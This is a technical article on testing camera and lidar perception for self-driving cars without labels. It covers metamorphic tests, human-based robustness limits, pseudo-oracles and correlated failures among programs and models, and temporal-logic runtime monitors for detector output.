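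In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected that the fog in the earlier study looked like scrambled smoke over a dimmed photograph and the rain was a group of lines, so a failure could be caused by either the network being tested or the picture. They instead used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They trained it on sunny frames from Udacity and 1,000 frames from each of two YouTube videos, one of heavy snow and one of hard rain, so that it could redraw a sunny frame as a snowy or rainy one.

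Their relation compares the network's two angles directly, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε, and needs no label at all. They tried values of ε from 10 to 40 degrees on three networks from the same contest:

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

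Rwightman was by far the most stable, even though Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above it in the contest. The contest results alone would not have revealed this difference in stability.

The rain results for Autumn are odd because the number of failing frames is the same at every value of ε. This means the generated rain changed the angle by more than 40 degrees on every frame that failed. Autumn may have a severe fault, or it may be reacting to something that all the generated rain images share and real rain lacks. Zhang and colleagues did not report a manual check that could show which explanation is right.

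### Pasting an extra object into a photograph

A steering network returns one number, but an object detector returns a list, so a different kind of relation can be tested. If someone adds a bird to a photograph of two elephants without covering either, the detector should still find both elephants. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang, 2019) presents MetaOD, a tool based on this relation, and reports tests of eight detectors, including the commercial services of Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

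The tool cuts objects out of 1,000 everyday photographs from COCO and discards the smallest 90%. For each of 500 other photographs, it picks a cut-out that resembles the objects already there, scales it to their average size and pastes it where it overlaps nothing. It then deletes the new object from the detector's output and compares the rest with the output for the original photograph. The original output serves as the reference labels, and the average precision has to be 100%. A box can move slightly as long as the IoU stays above a threshold such as 0.5.

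Of 292,206 altered images, 38,345 (13.1%) failed, with rates for the eight detectors ranging from 10.5% to 15.6%. In one failure, a cyclist and several cars disappeared from the output when the tool pasted in another vehicle. Because the tool searched for failures, these rates don't show how often the detectors would fail in ordinary use. In a preliminary trial with 14,850 images, pasting the new object close to an existing one caused 2,529 failures, compared with 1,454 for random positions. The tool therefore always started near an existing object. When an image failed, the tool moved the new object towards the centre of the others and kept the positions where the failure persisted.

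Wang's relation omits an obvious check: whether the detector found the pasted object. The tool could have checked this without labelling, because the tester knows exactly where the object is. Wang excluded the check because a badly blended cut-out can be hard to recognise, so missing it may not be a fault in the detector. A tester working with street scenes and well-drawn pedestrians might include it, but the result would then depend on the quality of the pasting.

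### Unrealistic pictures and false alarms

If a relation is true, every failed pair contains a wrong output. False alarms come from relations that are false for some images, or from tolerances that are too tight. Finding out how common false alarms are requires people to look at the failed pairs.

Tian and colleagues did this for all 6,339 failures and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. The share was 8% for the simple changes and less than 1% for fog. One of their examples is an image shifted by 50 pixels in both directions. Moving a picture of a road sideways has much the same effect as moving the car within its lane, so a driver might well steer differently. The researchers all reviewed the images and agreed on the verdicts, but they were judging their own tool, and they call the check subjective and approximate.

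The evidence from the other two studies is thinner. Wang sent about 800 of the failed images to the commercial services again and inspected the results. All the errors were objects that the detector had missed or invented, never a wrong class or a badly drawn box, but the paper doesn't give the share of false alarms. It does measure how natural the altered images look, by comparing the directions of edges and brightness changes in each image with those in the original, and reports agreement of 98% or more. This is weak evidence that the images look natural, because the tool changes only a small part of each picture, and even a car pasted into the sky would probably score about as well.

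*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes the snow and rain that DeepRoad generates as "assumed to keep the original semantic". This assumption can fail even when the picture looks realistic. A generator that redraws a street in snow may erase a distant pedestrian, and a detector would then be right to report no pedestrian. Better generators produce fewer pictures that look fake, but a realistic picture with a missing pedestrian is arguably worse for a tester than a fake-looking one, because nobody will notice the mistake. A partial safeguard is to show people a random sample of the generated pictures and ask whether everyone in the original is still visible.

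Relations need the same scrutiny as pictures. The plausible relation "mirroring an image does not change the class of an object" holds for pedestrians but not for arrows. A language model can produce a long list of relations in seconds, but each is only a candidate until somebody has checked it against the task. Running the candidates on the component under test and keeping those that hold would be a poor substitute for that check, because it would discard relations that expose faults and keep false ones that the component happens to satisfy.

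### Being wrong in the same way twice

If a detector misses a child behind a van in both an image and its mirrored copy, and its other detections match, the pair passes the mirror test. A detector that always returns an empty list would pass every mirror test.

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) showed the classifier ResNet50 three photographs of cars, and it recognised one. When they brightened each photograph slightly, all three answers stayed the same, so its consistency was 100%, while its accuracy was 33%.

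Suppose 1,000 images each contain one pedestrian, and a detector misses 50 of them. On the mirrored images, it misses 40 of the same people and 10 whom it found the first time. The outputs disagree on 20 images, and each disagreement reveals a real error. But the test catches only 10 of the original 50 misses, because the detector missed the other 40 people both times and its outputs for those images agree.

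If misses on the two versions were independent, a miss rate of 5% would lead us to expect 0.05 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 2.5 people to be missed in both, instead of 40. Independence is unlikely, however, because the reason for a miss is usually still present after the transformation, just as the van still hides the child in the mirror image.

Using more transformations helps only if some of them affect the cause of the miss. Brightening the picture may help a detector that overlooks people in dark clothes, and the disagreement will then reveal the original miss, but none of the usual transformations moves the van. Training can also make misses harder to detect. Developers often add mirrored copies of their images to the training set, and a detector trained on them will tend to give consistent answers in a mirror test, whether or not they are correct. The number of failed pairs would then fall even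 if the detector missed as many pedestrians as before.

So metamorphic tests mainly find instability, and a team still needs labelled images to find people the detector misses every time. Checks that compare successive video frames or different models' outputs can also pass when the same error appears in each.

### Limiting the change to what people tolerate

Neither steering study had a principled way to set how strong the fog or snow may be. Enough fog turns the picture plain grey, so that nobody could steer by it, while too little makes the test too easy. The 2022 paper bases its limit on human vision. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the component's either.

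Hu and colleagues started from a published checklist of hazards for computer vision and chose eight transformations, including frost, blur, noise, and changes of brightness and contrast. They could not simply set a limit on, say, the number of brightness steps, because brightening a dark photograph makes objects easier to see and brightening a bright one makes them harder to see. Instead they measured visual change,

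Δ = 1 − VIF

where VIF, short for visual information fidelity, is an established estimate of how much of the visual information in the original survives in the altered image. Δ is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, and approaches 1 as the picture becomes unreadable.

About 2,000 people then looked at original and altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and decided whether there was a car. For each transformation there were 1,000 pairs of images, with five answers per image. The researchers sorted the pairs by Δ and used a statistical test to find where people's performance dropped significantly. This gave two limits for each transformation and two requirements:

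- Correctness-preservation: up to the first limit, the component must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. Checking this needs labels.
- Prediction-preservation: up to the second limit, the component must keep its original answers at least as often as it does when the change is tiny. Checking this needs no labels.

For frost, the limits were Δ = 0.84 for correctness and Δ = 0.91 for keeping the same answer, so people could tolerate heavy frost. ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark of altered images, instead applies each transformation at five fixed strengths. Hu and colleagues found that its brightness changes exceeded what people tolerate, which could cause false alarms. Its frost, blur and noise stopped short of the limit, so the benchmark could miss failures on images that people can still recognize.

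None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but failing did not necessarily mean a large loss of accuracy. In the test with noise, ResNet50's accuracy was an estimated 0.0045 lower on altered images, with a standard error of 0.0061. To pass, it needed a confidence interval whose upper end was zero or below, but the upper end was 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061, or about 0.015. Even a network with no loss of accuracy would usually fail this test, because passing requires strong evidence that there is no loss. Some losses were large, though. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, one network's accuracy fell from 99% to 91% under contrast changes that people tolerate.

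Networks can also rank differently on the two requirements. One network ranked second of seven for correctness on CIFAR-10 images with JPEG compression but last for keeping its answers unchanged. Measuring only accuracy would not have shown how often the network's answers changed.

A larger study by the same group removed the upper limit and compared networks with people over the whole range, from the untouched image to complete distortion. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, used 14 transformations and 7,718 participants, who sorted images into 16 classes. Their main score is

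1 − (average human lead) / (average human performance)

where the lead counts as zero wherever the network does better than people. If people are right 80% of the time on average over the range, and their average lead over a network is 10 percentage points, the network scores 1 − 0.10/0.80 = 0.875. No network matched people over the whole range, and the few that did better at some levels of distortion did so by only a small margin. People also coped about equally well with different kinds of noise, whereas the networks reacted to them differently. A tester can therefore reuse one human experiment for several kinds of noise, but has to test the network on each.

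### What the human standard assumes

Hu and colleagues set the time limit of a fifth of a second to make the comparison with machines fair, but a driver who is unsure about a shape at the roadside looks again and also sees it move. People with more time could presumably recognize objects through more frost, so the limits on distortion are probably too lenient for a safety requirement. The participants were paid online workers who had passed a short qualification test, and their combined answers describe an average viewer rather than a careful one.

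The limits apply to groups of images. At Δ = 0.8, one photograph may be clear and another too obscured to recognize, depending on where the frost lies. A single failed pair below the limit therefore counts only as part of a failure rate, because it doesn't prove that the network made a mistake a person would have avoided.

The limits also do not carry over from one kind of image to another. The limit for keeping accuracy under frost was 0.84 on ordinary photographs but 0.61 on the tiny images of CIFAR-10. A team with a pedestrian detector would need to run its own experiment in which people look for pedestrians in street scenes. It would also have to extend the method from classifying images to drawing boxes around objects. Hu and colleagues define their requirements for detection as well but tested them only on classification.

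The measure of visual change works only for changes that alter pixels without moving them, such as noise, blur and shifts in colour. It doesn't cover camera rotation, and the group's first paper leaves open how to handle ordinary events on a street, such as a shadow across part of a person or a change of clothes.

Most importantly, the standard sets no requirement for cases where people fail. A car could meet it in full while missing everyone whom a human driver would miss at a glance. Hu and colleagues present human performance as a minimum for systems that take over human tasks, which is reasonable for the camera alone. But a pedestrian in a dark coat on an unlit road may be invisible to most drivers at a distance where a car with lidar could detect her easily.

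## Comparing a model with other programs and models

A metamorphic test runs one detector on two pictures, so it misses any weakness that affects both results in the same way. A tester can instead run two detectors on one picture and compare their lists of boxes. If another team built the second detector and trained it on different data, it may find a half-hidden child that the first one misses.

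In the terms that Davis and Weyuker introduced in 1981, the second detector is a pseudo-oracle, a separately built program for the same task. Testers speak of differential testing when they run several such programs on the same inputs and look for differences. Write f(x) for the output of the component under test and g(x) for that of the pseudo-oracle. If the task has only one right answer, there are two cases:

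- f(x) ≠ g(x): at least one of the programs is wrong.
- f(x) = g(x): both programs are right, or both made the same mistake.

When two programs disagree, someone has to look at the image to find out which is wrong. Agreement is evidence of correctness only if there is some reason to think the programs make different mistakes, since two copies of the same faulty program always agree. With object detectors, the tester also needs a rule for deciding whether two bounding boxes match, and a rule that is too strict will cause false alarms.

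Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe an argument common at the time for writing safety-critical software twice: testers could run both versions on huge numbers of inputs and accept every output on which the versions agreed, without checking any by hand. Some systems also compared two programs during operation. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap control system disconnected itself if the outputs of its two programs differed by more than a threshold. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its programs disagreed. Neither system had to identify the faulty program, because each had a safe fallback.

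### What shared misses cost

Take two pedestrian detectors, A and B, that each miss 1% of pedestrians, and run both on images that contain a million people. A misses 10,000 of them. The comparison reveals one of these misses only when B finds the person, so

share of A's misses exposed = 1 − P(B misses, given that A misses)

The result depends on how far the misses overlap:

| | Independent misses | B also misses 30% of the people A misses |
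|---|---|---|
| A's misses exposed | 9,900 (99%) | 7,000 (70%) |
| People both detectors miss | 100 (0.01%) | 3,000 (0.3%) |
| People only one detector finds | 19,800 | 14,000 |

The overlap makes joint misses 30 times as common. A tester without labels can't see this, because the comparison shows only the last row. Disagreements fall from 19,800 to 14,000 although neither detector has improved, so a team that judged its detectors by how rarely they disagree would mistake shared misses for progress.

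The team needs a labelled sample to measure the overlap. In a sample of 10,000 pedestrians, A would miss about 100. If B also missed 30 of those, the 95% confidence interval for the overlap would be roughly 21% to 39%. This estimate could still be too low, because the annotators may have overlooked some of the people that A and B both missed.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson ran their experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently. They were mainly interested in N-version programming, in which several programs run in parallel and a majority vote decides the output, but a tester who relies on a pseudo-oracle also assumes that separately written programs fail independently.

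Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification. They were told not to discuss it. The program receives simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. It checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size, and returns 241 yes-or-no values. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the faults that many programs shared.

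Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests. The oracle for the experiment was therefore also a pseudo-oracle. They accept that all 28 programs could share a fault, but point out that this would only strengthen their conclusion.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on only 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

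For example, version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 on which version 8 failed. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. If a tester had used version 20 as the pseudo-oracle for version 8, it would have been wrong on every input where version 8 failed. The comparison could then have revealed a failure of version 8 only if the two programs returned different wrong values.

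Some programs failed together because their programmers had made the same mistake. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers in borderline cases because a computer works with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification for either mistake. Other joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, in different parts of the programs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) analyses these faults.

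Programs can fail on the same inputs without sharing a fault, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one pedestrian in 30 is hard to see, and each of the two detectors misses 30% of these people at random, independently of the other, and never misses anyone else. Each detector then misses 1% of all pedestrians, and B misses 30% of the people A misses, as in the right-hand column of the table.

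More generally, let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. If two teams work independently, then over all inputs

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee published an analysis of this kind in 1985. It implies that a tester needs a pseudo-oracle that tends to fail on different inputs from the component under test, and that keeping the two teams apart isn't enough to ensure this.

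### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics thought that the problem was too small to allow much variety, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that students working without a prescribed method had produced poor programs. Avizienis conjectured that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults.

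Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by John Kelly, one of the critics, though Kelly may have deliberately chosen difficult inputs. The critics had cited a later Los Angeles study as contrary evidence, but Knight and Leveson found no sign that it had tested for independence. The study's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ.

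The best evidence against the critics came from another experiment, a NASA project that collected 20 programs from four universities. The programs' failures weren't independent either. Knight and Kelly both co-wrote the paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

Mark Joseph, another of the critics, argued that joint failures produce a wrong result only if the wrong outputs are similar. Knight and Leveson answered that when most of a system's programs fail, it has no right answer to act on, whether or not the wrong outputs match. That is a good reply for a missile launcher that relies on voting, but Joseph's objection matters more for testing. A tester who sees two different wrong answers still learns that something is wrong, so a count of joint failures can overstate how many failures a comparison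 would hide. The objection makes no difference for missed pedestrians, because two programs that miss the same person both leave that person off their lists, and the comparison shows no disagreement.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this one problem, not that N-version programming was useless. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue more generally that no experiment can justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs, independence predicts a joint failure once in 10 billion runs, and checking that prediction would take tens of billions of tests.

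### Programs written by language models

Writing 27 programs used to be expensive, but AI coding agents can now do it cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with an expected 115.

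Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. When the specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Using different programming languages didn't prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

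Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of this benefit came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied 224 programming-contest problems and 12 models, many of them small or fairly old. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, they found that 66% of pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. The figure was 72% for edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement possible with independent failures, and only 24% if the same model wrote all five.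 Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

The chance estimate assumes that all tests within each group are equally hard, so some of the excess in shared failures probably comes from differences in difficulty rather than from anything the models have in common. Whatever their cause, shared failures are equally harmful to a tester who uses one program to check another. It is therefore better to get the second program from a different model, and preferably to measure which models' failures overlap least.

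### Networks that learned from similar data

Comparing two models won't reveal what both overlook. Developers often start from the same published architecture or pretrained weights, and two pedestrian detectors may have learned from the same images and labels, just as two programmers at different universities may have read the same textbook. Both detectors may then overlook whatever the labels leave out.

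The relabelled KITTI images are a likely example. Comparing the three detectors trained on the original labels with one another would probably have failed to reveal many of the objects those labels lacked. Grounding DINO, the only one of the four detectors whose score rose on the new labels, would have been a better pseudo-oracle, even though it scored lowest on the original ones.

DeepXplore, a tool that Pei and colleagues published in 2017, was an early application of differential testing to neural networks. It compares several networks for the same task and treats a disagreement as a sign of an error, so testers don't need labels for new inputs. It also measures neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the test inputs activate. Marijan and Gotlieb point out that a set of inputs can activate every neuron and still miss an error that all the compared networks make.

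The largest measurement of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. In another collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

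Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures. If detectors follow the same pattern, comparing two of them will become less useful as both get better, because they will share a larger fraction of their remaining errors.

These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, whereas the 30% in the table of pedestrian misses is the chance that B is wrong when A is. Two models can give different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, but two detectors that miss the same child always agree. Kim and colleagues' results give reason to expect that detectors' errors will overlap, but a team still has to measure how much.

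### A larger model that writes the labels

A detector in a car has limited hardware and a fraction of a second to process each image. A larger model running offline in a data centre can spend minutes on the same image and can also use later frames. If a child hidden behind a van walks out two seconds after the image was taken, the larger model can trace her path backwards and put a box where she stood. A team can then use its output as reference labels for millions of frames.

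The offline model is free of the car's limits on time and computing power, and later frames may reveal what an obstruction hides in a single image. But it is much less independent of the detector if both learned from the same human labels. The worst arrangement is to train the detector on the offline model's labels and then test it against more of them, because the test then largely measures how well the detector reproduces the offline model's output.

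Kim and colleagues tested using one language model's answers to grade other models, as teams do when they use model judges for text. The grading model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This overstatement was often larger for models from the same company as the grading model. The grading model also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were mistaken.

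The same would happen with pedestrians. Suppose the offline model misses 0.5% of people, and the car's detector misses those same people and another 0.5%. The detector's true miss rate is 1%, but the test reports about 0.5%. If the detector found everybody, the test would count the people the offline model had missed as false positives. Kim and colleagues recommend checking the error for each pair of models against reliable labels, so automatic labelling reduces human labelling without replacing it.

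### A second sensor

A pseudo-oracle should fail on different inputs from the system it checks, and different sensors have trouble with different scenes. Darkness hides a pedestrian from an ordinary camera but not from a lidar, which sends out its own light. A lidar can also detect that a life-size poster of a woman is flat. But if both sensors are on the car's roof, a van can hide a child from both.

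In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) built a monitor that compares two object detectors on a one-eighth-scale model car. One detector uses a stereo camera and the other a lidar camera, and each produces a list of objects. The monitor keeps only the objects inside a zone around the car, whose size depends on factors such as speed and steering. It then compares the objects' class, distance, width and height, and reports an inconsistency if any object has no match in the other list within the permitted differences.

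The team tried three static scenes. When only the lidar camera detected a wooden dummy inside the zone, the monitor reported an inconsistency. When the dummy stood outside the zone, the monitor ignored it. When both sensors detected a traffic light, the monitor reported agreement. The team expected all three results, but the scenes test whether the comparison works, not how often both sensors miss the same person.

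That question matters because the monitor counts two empty lists as consistent, so if both detectors miss the child, it reports no problem. The detectors are also less independent than the word "redundant" suggests. Both use the same type of neural network, YOLO Nano, and both lists take their distances from the lidar camera, so a faulty distance measurement could affect both in the same way. A second sensor gives the most independence if different software interprets its data, such as a program that groups lidar points into obstacles without trying to recognise people.

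### A surrogate built from several sources of knowledge

A pseudo-oracle doesn't have to perform the whole task. Guerriero, in *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem* (2020), proposes an "oracle surrogate", a collection of rules that each recognise some failures without knowing the right output. The rules come from three sources:

- Knowledge of the task. For example, if a car's proximity alarm is on and the car is moving faster than 0.1 km/h, the test fails.
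- The training data. An algorithm extracts rules that link features of the input to the expected output.
- The behaviour of the component under test. Another algorithm learns which patterns in its outputs or internal activity tend to accompany failures.

Rules about the task can be completely independent of the training data, but they cover only the failures that somebody thought of. Rules from the training data inherit its label errors and gaps. Rules about the component's behaviour need examples of its past failures, so they may not catch new kinds of failure. They may also not work when a detector misses a child but shows no sign of uncertainty.

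Guerriero tried the surrogate on a network that reads handwritten digits, using 20,000 test images in each of five runs. For comparison, he also took a majority vote between that network and two others and treated the winning answer as correct. The true labels showed how well each method estimated reliability, the share of correct answers:

| Oracle | Reliability, average | Failures reported per 20,000 tests |
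|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.96 | about 800 |
| Majority of three networks | 0.986 | about 290 |
| Surrogate | 0.923 | about 1,540 |

The vote caught at most 290 of the 800 real failures, even if it raised no false alarms. In many of the failures it missed, either the other two networks must have made the same mistake as the network under test, or all three must have given different answers, in which case the procedure accepted the answer of the network under test.

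The surrogate erred in the other direction, and at least 700 of the failures it reported were false alarms. Guerriero argues that in safety work it is better for an estimate to be too low. But an oracle that reported every test as a failure would also give a low estimate, and the results don't show how many of the 800 real failures the surrogate found. The surrogate also had help in the experiment, because its rules about the task relied on knowing whether each digit was below 5. The tester could know that only from the labels that the method was supposed to do without.

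## Checking outputs against rules of time and physics

When two detectors both miss a child, comparing their lists of detected objects does not expose the error. A tester can still catch some of these errors by checking one detector's output across frames. If it reports a child at the kerb in one frame and at almost the same place a fifth of a second later, she was also there in between, and any list for a frame in between that omits her is wrong. This check does not require labelled frames.

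This way of testing comes from engineers who build cyber-physical systems. They write conditions that every correct run must meet, such as "after a brake command, the speed falls to zero within four seconds". A program called a monitor then checks recordings of runs against these conditions. For a detector, such conditions are partial specifications, because many wrong sequences of outputs also meet them.

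### Statements about a sequence

In ordinary logic, a statement such as "the list contains a pedestrian" is true or false of one frame. Temporal logic adds operators for frames in order:

- □φ ("always"): φ holds in this frame and in every later one.
- ◇φ ("eventually"): φ holds in this frame or in some later one.
- ○φ ("next"): φ holds in the next frame.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or later, and φ holds in every frame before that.

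Let p stand for "the list contains a pedestrian", and suppose p is true, true, false and true in four successive frames. In the first frame, □p is false, while ◇p and ○p are true. The statement □(p → ○p) means that whenever the list contains a pedestrian, the next one does too. It is false here because the second frame's list contains a pedestrian and the third's does not. The arrow means "if … then", and logicians count such a statement as true whenever its first half is false.

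These operators are enough for a single value such as a speed or a temperature, but not for a detector's list of objects, whose length can change from frame to frame. Adel Dokhanchi and colleagues developed Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) for such lists in 2018. In a patent on the method, Arizona State University's *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, each detected object is a record with an identity number, a class, a confidence and a box. A TQTL formula can refer to every object a in frame x (∀a@x) or to some object b in frame y (∃b@y). It can also store the current frame number under a name, written "x.", so that a later part of the formula can refer to it.

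### A rule for one pedestrian

Take this requirement: if the detector reports a pedestrian with high confidence, it must keep reporting a pedestrian nearby for the next three frames, unless she may be leaving the image. A program can't check "high", "nearby" or "may be leaving" until somebody chooses numbers. With thresholds like those in the patent, the rule is

□ x. ∀a@x [ C(x,a) = Pedestrian ∧ P(x,a) > 0.7 ∧ Inside(x,a) →

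□ y. ( x ≤ y ≤ x + 3 → ∃b@y [ C(y,b) = Pedestrian ∧ P(y,b) > 0.6 ∧ dist(x,y,a,b) < 40 ] ) ]

C is the class, P is the confidence, and dist is the distance in pixels between the centres of the two boxes. Inside is true if the box is at least 40 pixels from every edge of the image, since someone who moves less than 40 pixels in three frames can't have left the image. The second confidence threshold is lower so that a small dip, such as from 0.71 to 0.69, doesn't break the rule.

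The "quality" in the logic's name is a score that replaces true and false. For example, a confidence of 0.72 against a threshold of 0.6 can score 0.12. "Some" takes the highest score among the objects, "every" and "always" take the lowest, and a positive overall score means that the recording satisfies the rule. Users define the scores and need to take some care when one formula mixes confidences with measurements in pixels.

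The rule can also raise false alarms. With frames 0.04 seconds apart, it covers 0.12 seconds. If the car turns at 30 degrees per second, the camera rotates by 3.6 degrees in that time, and with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person near the centre of the image shifts by about 63 pixels. The detector's output then fails the rule even if the pedestrian is standing still and the detector found her in every frame. The output also fails when somebody walks behind a van, although a detector that works on single images is right to stop reporting her.

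### Ten frames with a gap

Suppose a woman walks slowly through the middle of the image, and the detector loses her in frames 5 and 6:

| Frame | Confidence | Later frames the rule covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 2, 3, 4 | holds |
| 2 | 0.92 | 3, 4, 5 | fails at 5 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 4, 5, 6 | fails at 5 and 6 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 5, 6, 7 | fails at 5 and 6 |
| 5 | no detection | none | holds |
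| 6 | no detection | none | holds |
| 7 | 0.72 | 8, 9, 10 | holds |
| 8 | 0.85 | 9, 10 | holds |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10 | holds |
| 10 | 0.91 | none | holds |

"Always" requires every row to hold, so the recording fails, and the monitor can flag frames 5 and 6. This shows only that the detections contradict each other. The woman could have been a reflection that the detector was right to drop, but then the earlier detections were wrong.

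Suppose the detector is blind and returns an empty list in all ten frames. Every row then looks like row 5. The rule applies only to pedestrians the detector reports, so it holds throughout. The quality score doesn't reveal the failure either, because the minimum of an empty set of scores is, by the usual convention, plus infinity, which is the best possible result. A detector that labels a litter bin as a pedestrian in all ten frames, with a confidence of 0.9, also passes.

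A simple precaution is to report how often the rule had anything to check. It applied to eight of the ten frames in the first recording and to none in the second. A count of zero is suspicious if the street was busy, so whoever reads the report also needs to know how busy the street was.

### What the experiments measured

The early experiments mostly show that such rules work on real detectors. One rule, which Skysong Innovations gives on its licensing page for the invention, is that if a detector identifies a cyclist with a probability above 70%, the probability must not fall below 60% in the next five frames. The patent also has a looser version, which allows a pedestrian instead if the confidence is above 0.6 and the pedestrian is within 40 pixels of the cyclist's old position. The recorded detections satisfy that version. The looser rule is reasonable if the tester only wants to know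 whether the detector keeps finding the person, but it hides a change of class, and a car may use the class to predict where the person will go.

*Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues) applies TQTL to two detectors, YOLO and SqueezeDet, without labels. *Safety Monitoring for Pedestrian Detection in Adverse Conditions* (Mallick, Ghosal and colleagues) combines TQTL with a pseudo-oracle. It uses a formula to find image sequences on which a detector such as YOLO fails to detect pedestrians properly, then runs a model specialised for bad weather on the same images.

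A monitor can also run while the car is driving. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) connects one to a driving simulator and to a detector and tracker. In one simulated scene, a cyclist crosses a poorly lit road after sunset, and in another, a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly steps out. The main rule is that if an object has a confidence above 0.8 and is well inside the image, the previous frame must contain the same object with a confidence above 0.7.

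This rule would miss the gap in the ten-frame example. The detector finds the woman again in frame 7 with a confidence of 0.72, which is too low for the rule to apply. In frame 8 the confidence rises to 0.85 and the rule applies, but it is satisfied because the confidence in frame 7 was just above the second threshold. A detector can therefore pass this check after a gap if its confidence recovers gradually, though it would fail if its confidence recovered at once.

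Their second rule requires each box to overlap its predecessor by at least 30%, but the printed formula appears to contain a mistake. It is satisfied when the previous frame contains any object for which the statement "if this is the same object, the boxes overlap" is true. Because that statement is automatically true for a different object, a box could jump across the image undetected as long as the previous frame also contained, for example, a parked car. The formula needs "and" in place of "if". The program may well work as intended, but a team should test every rule on a recording that ought to fail before trusting its passes.

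For each rule, the monitor needed about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects in view and about half a millisecond with ten, which is fast enough for a car. The time grows exponentially with the number of objects that a single rule has to relate to one another. The experiment measured only computing time, so it doesn't show how many of the detector's failures the rules caught.

### Rules about space and speed

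TQTL can't express that one object hides another or that a box contains something. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, therefore combined it with a logic that describes regions, their overlaps and their areas, to form Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). STPL can express that every 3D box must contain at least one lidar point, which catches boxes around empty air, or that a car's box must overlap its earlier position by at least 10% for at least three frames.

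They also require the system to assign each object a class within a second of first detecting it, and to keep that class until the object disappears. In a short KITTI sequence, SqueezeDet broke this rule by classifying a person as a cyclist in the first two frames and as a pedestrian in the third. If the rule is too strict, they suggest requiring the right class in four frames out of five. But without labels, a monitor can only check that the class is the *same* in four frames out of five, so a detector that always classifies a pedestrian as a cyclist passes.

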